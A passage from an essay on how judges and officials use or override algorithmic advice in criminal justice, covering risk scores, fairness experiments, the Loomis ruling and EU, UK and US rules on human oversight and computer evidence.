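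In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both judges blamed AI tools. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, a similar product. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

Anyone could have found these errors in minutes by looking up the quotations, and the losing side's lawyers had a strong reason to do so. Mistakes that favour nobody, or that hurt a defendant whose lawyer is overworked, could easily go unnoticed.

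### Why some officials resist and others defer

Professional confidence alone doesn't seem to explain judges' resistance. In lab experiments, experienced forecasters listened to algorithms less than lay people did, but detectives and prison staff are experienced professionals too. Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool mainly because it gave them almost no information, which would be a sensible reason for a novice to ignore it too.

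Judges frequently override machine advice even though bail hearings often last only a few minutes, so lack of time doesn't explain why some groups follow the advice more than others either. A hurried judge may fall back on habit instead of the machine, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done once the policy was no longer new. A hurried detective with no suspect has no earlier view to fall back on, so the match provides a suspect.

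Fear of blame explains more. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score which misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the officials who use it, so judges have a reason not to rely on a doubtful tool. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can also protect judges from blame. Yet in 162 of the 232 cases in which the Dane County judge departed from the printed advice, the advice was cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. A judge who cared only about blame would rarely do this, because any later crime would look like the judge's fault. Part of the reason may be that Dane County's commissioners, unlike Kentucky's judges, don't face elections.

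Most of these cases fit the explanation that officials are more likely to reject a machine's advice when evidence against it reaches them without a search. Screeners in Allegheny County had the caller's story and the family's file. At a bail hearing, a defence lawyer may describe the person's job and family while the prosecutor argues the opposite. A detective with a face-recognition match has a photo that looks right, and has to go out and find any alibi that would contradict it. Skitka's students also had to look for contrary evidence, by checking the gauges in the simulator, and most of them seem not to have done so.

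This compares very different jobs, and no study has varied the availability of evidence while keeping the officials and the tool the same. It also can't explain why most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study chose the wrong cases to override, doing no better than chance even though they had more information than the algorithm and heard from both sides.

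## Reasons, answerability and the rules that keep a person in charge

If most judges override a good algorithm in the wrong cases, a court that cared only about correct predictions would stop them. But legal systems mostly require a person to decide, partly because people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Other arguments for a human decider would hold even if the machine were always more accurate, because they concern what a court owes the person it locks up.

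### Reasons that a defendant can dispute

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts were distinctive because the person affected takes part in the decision by offering proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that such procedures respect people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on both to explain what might be lost if a machine replaced the judge.

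Suppose a judge refuses a woman bail because she missed two hearings. If she shows that she was in hospital for one and that the court sent the notice of the other to an old address, the judge must find another reason or release her. If she learns only that her risk score is 5 out of 6, she can't rebut the reasons behind it. A court that uses a published checklist can tell her which facts added points, so she can correct a wrong one. But the checklist has no place for her excuse, and the court can't use the points to explain why missing a hearing while in hospital should count against her.

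Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, accept that people often decide badly, but deny that a machine makes the same decision with fewer flaws. They think a verdict can be correct, but doubt that a sentence can be, because how long it should be depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending, but it can't determine how many months that risk should add to the sentence. The risk isn't a fixed fact about the person either, because the sentence, the prison and the help available on release all affect it.

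They also defend emotion, which, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, they treat as partly an awareness of what matters. A judge who feels pity may therefore have noticed something that ought to count. This argument is most convincing at sentencing, where the law often makes remorse and hardship relevant, and less so on a point of law, as in the war crimes experiment, where sympathy for the defendant was irrelevant.

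Unlike a risk score, a language model can now write fluently about remorse. That wouldn't impress Solove and Matsumi, who distinguish understanding emotions from imitating what people say about them.

### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Volokh thinks this distinction shouldn't matter. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would mark them without knowing who wrote which. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. The panel could mark for compassion as well as legal soundness. If the program won on both, Volokh would accept it, because he thinks courts need compassionate judgments, whether or not the judge feels compassion.

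He takes the opposing view seriously and has translated a song about it, Yuliy Kim's "The Lawyer's Waltz". Kim wrote it in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The narrator can't believe that the judges, who have families and grey hair, fail to understand other people like them. Many defendants hope for that understanding from a human judge, but having human judges didn't help the accused in the song.

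Volokh wants the program to give the most persuasive argument for its result, not a true account of how it got there, and he thinks human judges often do the same without realising it. The harder problem for him is that if the missed hearings weren't why the woman was refused bail, disproving them may only lead the program to write another argument for the same result. A stubborn judge could do that too, but with a program, her lawyer could ask the court to correct the record and run the case again. If the result stayed the same whatever she disproved, the stated reasons would have had little to do with it.

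### Whether machines face a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. We expect a judge to explain a sentence by saying what they believed and were trying to achieve, not by describing their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's decisions should be explained in a similar way, and that describing its inner workings is often neither necessary nor helpful.

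Woods goes further and calls the general attitude a prejudice. The forms of "robophobia" he lists include demanding better performance and a better process from machines than from people. On this view, a defendant who would accept "I find the witness credible" from a judge but wants the source code from a machine is holding the machine to an unfair standard, and may be harming himself if the machine is more accurate.

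In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They apply the argument to fields such as automated transport.

The Dutch risk score OxRec suggests why a court might want a higher standard too. An explanation like "his risk is high because he is young and misuses drugs" would have sounded sensible even though the software was using the wrong formula, and only an inspection revealed the error. Nobody can inspect a judge this way, and a judge's private error doesn't spread to every court in the country. So Zerilli and colleagues may be right about what a defendant needs to hear, but an inspector still needs a kind of access to the software that nobody would ask for, or could get, with a person.

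### Someone to answer for the decision

A court also needs someone who will answer for the decision. A judge who jails someone can face an appeal, public criticism and, in serious cases, removal from office. A program can't feel shame or lose its job. People at the agency that bought it can, but many people usually share responsibility for a program, and each can blame someone else.

Human judges are less answerable than they may seem. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, even malicious ones. But they do have to account for their decisions by putting their names to them and often defending them in writing.

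Putting a person in charge can also create only the appearance of responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A probation officer is in that position when she must sign a report containing a score she can't check. The defendant can blame her if the score is wrong, even though she couldn't have prevented the mistake.

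### Condemnation by a fellow citizen

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from a penalty such as a parking ticket because it expresses the community's disapproval and resentment. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), Antony Duff treats punishment as a message to the offender, who is still a member of the community and should be able to understand the message and respond to it.

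If they are right, the argument for a human judge is that condemning someone means holding them to a standard that the judge shares and could also be held to. Software is not subject to any such standard, so it can't condemn anyone, though it can predict what a person will do or calculate the usual sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make the related argument that in a democracy, those who judge should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. Software can't meet that condition because, unlike a human judge, it can't be put on trial.

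This argument faces at least two objections. First, a community can condemn through its written law, and a mandatory minimum sentence expresses disapproval even when the judge who imposes it disagrees. Second, defendants may not regard the judge as one of their own. Mystal describes American justice as systematically unfair to Black people, which is partly a complaint that the community's disapproval falls on them unequally.

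The argument is also narrower than it may seem. A bail decision doesn't condemn anyone, because the law presumes a person awaiting trial innocent, so the argument gives no reason to keep a machine from deciding who goes home before trial. At sentencing, it doesn't rule out advice from a machine. A judge who reads a machine's proposal, thinks about it and sincerely adopts it still condemns the offender, though one who signs it without reading does not.

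Woods's charge of prejudice doesn't really answer these arguments. He compares how well people and machines perform a task, but if part of the task is for a fellow citizen to condemn the offence, a machine can't perform it at all. He accepts that patients who prefer human doctors because doctors treat them with dignity might be better off with them, even if machines had some advantages. A defendant could say the same of judges. But anyone who makes this argument should be willing to say how many extra mistakes they would accept for the sake of dignity, since other people will go to jail because of those mistakes.

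### What people think of a robot court

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people find a machine judge less fair than a human one. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans, a sample matched to the population, a story about John Smith, aged 25. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he was always refused. The versions also varied in whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the method was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. The stories described the person and the algorithm as equally competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

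A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 people. This table gives the average change in the fairness rating.

| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but only by about half a point. In the second experiment, when the algorithm's process included a hearing and its decision was easy to understand, participants rated it about as fair as a human judge with neither feature.

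This comparison is too favourable to the algorithm, because a court could also have the human judge hold a hearing and use a clear method. These changes raised human judges' ratings by about as much as the algorithm's, so the gap in ratings would return. The result matters most where the choice is between a hurried judge who decides on paper and a machine that offers a hearing.

The size of the gap did not differ significantly between the three stories in the first experiment, even though moral judgement matters most and the stakes are highest at sentencing. Chen and colleagues also asked what people believed about the decider. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's point of view accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2%.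 These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, such as that no unmeasured attitude affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. If they are roughly right, people are bothered mostly because they suspect the machine will get it wrong, and better evidence of its accuracy might reduce that suspicion.

The participants were reading about a stranger, and people facing jail themselves may care more about being heard. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that could supposedly judge his credibility and emotions, and participants had to take that ability on trust. A court could also raise its fairness ratings by holding hearings that changed nothing. Still, public opinion matters because people are more likely to obey a law they consider fair. Even Volokh concedes that if the public won't accept machine judges, that may be reason enough not to have them.

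### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on risk scores left judges in charge of sentencing and tried to make them use the scores carefully. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued, among other things, that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that the scores rested on statistics about other people.

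In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Solove and Matsumi report that it reasoned that COMPAS merely gave the judge "more complete information". But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it may wrongly rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

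The main limit seems hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence within the legal range, and even an honest judge may not know whether the score made those reasons seem more convincing.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning About Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 people with jury experience a set of 50 real cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, and participants got no better at telling who would reoffend. With striking graphic warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. The participants weren't judges, but the court had no evidence that the warnings would work better on judges.

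### Duties to oversee and rights to contest in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing and the courts, such as tools that help judges research and apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

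These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and in Skitka's simulator explaining the bias to people only partly remedied it. The Act also requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule on the ground that it is disproportionate, and the police are the users whose mistakes lead to arrests.

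A right to contest a decision gives the task of finding errors to the person with the most reason to look for them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can often demand human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive covers police and criminal courts. It bans harmful decisions of this kind unless a law permits them and guarantees at least human intervention.

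Both sets of rules depend on the word "solely". If a person makes the final decision, however carelessly, the organisation can say that the decision wasn't solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling concerned the general regulation, but a suspect could argue that a risk score which officers nearly always follow should also count as an automated decision.

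The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations take more decisions by machine alone, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or race. People can still object to a decision and ask for an explanation, human intervention and reconsideration. The police have similar duties, with exceptions. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. This is a better test than whether a person signed the form, but somebody has to prove what the officer did, and the officer's employer usually holds the evidence.

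California's Senate Bill 574 would set a more direct rule for private disputes by forbidding arbitrators to delegate any of their decision-making to generative AI. It would also require lawyers to check AI-written material. The state Senate passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. It applies to lawyers and arbitrators, so it would not stop a criminal judge from relying on a model.

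### When English courts presume that computers work

When a machine produces evidence of guilt, the law has to settle who must prove that the machine was working. In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever offered a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record.

In practice, this often required very little. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working, although the detective was not a computer expert. The rule could also exclude good evidence. In one drink-driving case, a lower court overturned the conviction because the breath tester's clock was more than an hour slow, although the clock did not affect the alcohol reading. The Lords restored the conviction in 1997.

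The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal that year, partly because the people who certified computers often couldn't detect the errors that mattered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts returned to an older presumption, first applied to mechanical instruments, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

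In theory, the defendant only has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the machine was reliable. But a defendant who can't see the error logs, as the subpostmasters couldn't, has no way to produce that evidence.

Restoring section 69 wouldn't solve this by itself, because a confident manager could again declare that the system worked. Marshall and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, proposed a better rule in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. The party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors, audits and records of how faults were handled. If those gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence. The disclosure step would have required the Post Office to hand over the information it was withholding.

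The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on replacing the presumption in January 2025. It wanted to prevent another Horizon scandal without making every prosecutor prove that a phone had recorded a text message correctly. Any reform has to specify which computer evidence needs proof of reliability, and American rule-makers have found this surprisingly hard.

### The stalled American rule on machine evidence

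In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and be based on reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. A party can try to avoid this test by offering a program's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to that output. It would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

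The judiciary's evidence committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. Trial lawyers feared that the rule would also cover surveillance footage and location data, which courts have admitted for years. Others warned that only rich parties could afford experts to examine a complex system. Some critics argued that the rule might make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow this, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

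On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, and in June the body above it sent the proposal back for more study. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

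Roth has suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". That sounds more workable, because it would include a program's identification of the person in a picture but not the picture itself. It also avoids having to decide what counts as AI. Whether the software was AI or an ordinary accounting program like Horizon would matter little to a defendant.

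Even if Rule 707 passed, it would leave a large gap. The federal evidence rules mostly don't apply at bail hearings or sentencing, where courts use risk scores. State courts, which handle most American criminal cases, have their own rules. A prosecutor might have to prove that a program that identified a voice was reliable, while the judge who later sentenced the speaker could use a risk score without such proof.

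### Whether a human overseer can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to automated advice, miss its errors, and override it in ways that make decisions less accurate. The policies therefore fail to help, and they also do harm by making faulty tools look safe enough to adopt and shifting the blame to the people overseeing them.

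Green also sees a conflict in what governments want from these systems. They buy algorithms for consistency and then ask people to supply flexibility, usually without saying when flexibility should take priority. Officials make the system less consistent whenever they override a score, but they give up some discretion if they follow it. Solove and Matsumi add that officials who depart from a score may have to justify themselves at length, while those who follow it don't.

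The evidence doesn't support the most pessimistic version of this criticism. Screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and the Dane County judge made fewer needless demands for cash bail than there would have been under the PSA's recommendations. But those officials had other evidence, and nobody had shown in advance that their oversight would work. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

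Such evidence needn't be hard to collect. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. A probation service could put wrong scores into closed files and count how many wrong and correct scores its officers rejected. If the officers rejected both equally often, the service would know that their review added nothing to accuracy.

This criticism does not refute the arguments from reasons, responsibility and condemnation. A society may want a person to pronounce a sentence even if that person is bad at spotting software errors. But it then needs some other protection against those errors, most obviously proof before use that the software is reliable, and independent audits afterwards.

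Requiring proof that a device works before it is used puts the burden on the party that wants the device and has the information about it. But that party also stands to gain if the device passes. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems for policing and justice will assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. A test before use can also miss a fault that arises later, when somebody installs or changes the software.

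An independent audit can catch such a fault, as the Dutch inspectors eventually did, but only if someone with the right to see the code has a duty to check it regularly. Courts could refuse to admit a score unless the installed version had been audited recently. The defence should then receive the audit too, because the defendant knows whether the facts in their own case are true, and an auditor reviewing thousands of cases may not.
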